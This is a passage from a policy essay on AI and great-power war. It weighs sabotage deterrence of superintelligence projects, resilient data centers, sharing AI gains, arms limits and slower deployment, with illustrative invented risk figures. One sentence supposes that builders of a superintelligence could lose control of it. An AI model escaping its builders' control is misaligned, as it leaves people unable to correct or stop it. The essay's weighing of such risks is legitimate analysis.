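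These analysts are more hopeful about such promises in realistic cases, where rivals are unsure whether America could gain such power or would abuse it. A promise then only needs to reduce the rival's fear enough to make war a bad choice, and it may only need to last until the rival catches up. This should apply even more to AI short of superintelligence, because a rival's nuclear weapons already protect its survival. But a promise to respect a country's survival doesn't settle who will control Taiwan.

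The AGI Rideout strategy, proposed by Frelinger and Mueller, deals more directly with weapons. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The goal is to avoid disaster however quickly the technology advances, rather than to win the race or slow it. This is probably the proposal best suited to the danger of a limited war, because it tries to stop a temporary lead in drones or missiles from becoming an opportunity to attack. But a rival may not be able to tell a program to counter its forces from an attempt to defeat them, since interceptors bought to protect an air base from drones, for example, could also cover an offensive.

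Both RAND proposals also conflict with MAIM over whether data centers should be easy to attack. Iran has already bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, during its war with the United States. Burdette and Demelash, Mazarr, and Frelinger and Mueller all favor resilience, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid hardening data centers in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. They fear that a country unable to disrupt a rival's project might choose outright war.

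Whether a facility should be kept vulnerable may depend on what it is used for. Keeping an experimental recursion project vulnerable gives other countries a way to stop it without a war, but doing the same with the computers that run hospitals, factories and power grids exposes civilians and invites attacks in any crisis. Delaney suggests building data centers away from critical infrastructure so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. That would help only if companies kept research separate from everyday services, and they may find it cheaper to use the same chips for both.

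### Comparing the remedies

Countries could extend the threat of sabotage to dominance without superintelligence. A country would then hesitate to automate so fast that its rivals felt helpless, and a rival that feared decline could slow that country without invading it. But countries would have to agree on what level of growth or armament was too high. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call "AGI" a vacuous threshold for sabotage, and "too large an economy" would be no clearer. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage distinguishes a preemptive strike from a threat to use force against a country that breaks well-defined safety standards. Nobody has proposed a comparable standard for economic success. A wider threat could also make sabotage seem a legitimate response to a rival's economic success.

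Sharing the gains addresses the cause of the fear by slowing the shift in relative economic size. In the earlier example of equal economies growing at 30 and 3 percent a year, the faster one has 76 percent of their combined output after five years. If it sold the other enough chips and AI services to grow at 20 percent, its share would be 60 percent. It would gain about two percentage points a year instead of five, while still growing much faster. Continued trade would also reduce the fear of exclusion that contributed to Japan's attack in 1941.

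A rival given access to the leader's chips could use them to design weapons, automate its arms factories or begin recursive self-improvement, so sharing could make economic dominance less likely but superintelligence more likely. Sharing could also frighten the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right that countries are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, a leader that regretted sharing might attack. Selling access from the start seems safer than giving up a monopoly later, because the leader never gets used to having one.

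Governments could instead limit the weapons that make a crisis most dangerous, such as large networks of missile interceptors or drones that follow missile submarines. This would reduce the advantage of striking first without restricting most of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members might require separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant systems and exclude other suppliers.

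Automated industry would make such limits easier to break. Suppose a treaty allows each country 1,000 interceptors, and one country could convert its robot factories to make 2,000 a month. If inspectors took three months to confirm a violation, that country would have 7,000 by then. The other side might do better to keep its own factories ready to convert, which would preserve much of the suspicion the treaty was meant to reduce. Limits on interceptors would also do little to reduce a lead in ships or missiles.

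A country can protect its second-strike forces on its own. Doing so makes a losing side less likely to fear for its survival, and it makes a preventive war of conquest pointless. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War forces to keep the nuclear balance stable, even when this made it somewhat less able to win a nuclear war. Fearon thinks countries could restore their deterrents if AI weakened them, but expects the effort to bring arms racing and new risks. Pruet and colleagues illustrate how hard it might be to keep up. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century's worth of progress would arrive by 2040, before the last of America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines had entered service. They do not present this as a forecast, and most research on submarines suggests slower progress.

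A limited war would still be possible even if nuclear forces were perfectly secure. That security could make such a war more tempting if leaders felt sure that neither side would dare to escalate. Protecting nuclear forces also does not give a country that expects to lose Taiwan, or its access to chips, a reason to delay an attack.

Slower deployment would give both sides more time to make concessions, adjust their forces and find faults in new systems. In the example of two equal economies, cutting the faster one's growth from 30 to 15 percent a year would roughly halve the speed of the shift. But both sides would have to slow down, because a leader that did so alone would eventually lose its advantage to its rival and could start a power shift in the opposite direction. Kreps's worry about a long, ambiguous period before AGI would also apply, since suspicious governments would have more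 time to misjudge each other.

Delaney thinks China might accept limits on its own AI if it were worried enough to attack America's. Brundage suggests checking such a bargain by accounting for how countries use all but an acceptably small amount of their computing power. This would be more practical for a few large training runs than for millions of business applications. Slowing deployment without slowing research could also be dangerous, because a country might develop much better AI than its factories and armed forces were allowed to use, then deploy it all at once in a crisis.

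Secure nuclear forces and defenses that deny either side a quick victory are probably the most useful of these measures for a conflict over Taiwan, because neither depends on trust. Sharing gains would do more to address a long economic decline. Widening the sabotage threat looks like the worst choice, because it would risk war over activities that countries have the strongest reasons to continue.

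### Dangerous does not mean more dangerous

Even if permitted competition could cause a great-power war, a bid for superintelligence might still be worse. To compare them, we would need to know how likely each is to cause a war, how long the danger would last, and what else could go wrong.

Nobody knows the risks well enough to say whether a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous than economic and military competition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the race carried a 5 percent chance of war each year and lasted two years, while the competition carried a 0.5 percent chance each year and lasted thirty. The competition would be more likely to cause a war in the end, with a total chance of 14 percent against 10. But if the race also carried a 10 percent chance that its builders would lose control of the system, its total chance of war or loss of control would be about 19 percent,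 and the race would be more dangerous.

The better policy also depends on what a prohibition would achieve. Suppose that threatening sabotage halved the risk of war from a race to superintelligence, but that extending the threat to economic competition would double the annual risk of war from that competition. The chance of war over thirty years of competition would then rise from 14 to 26 percent. It would make sense to forbid only superintelligence, even if ordinary competition was the more likely cause of war. So critics of the strategy have to show that a different rule would make the competition safer.

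The strategy's defenders also have to justify the competition it permits. The greater danger of superintelligence doesn't make this competition safe, or mean that governments should encourage it without trying to limit the harm. A country that wins the economic competition will also have the chips, money and automated workers to try to build superintelligence by having AI improve itself. Some of the danger of superintelligence therefore comes from the competition that the strategy allows.
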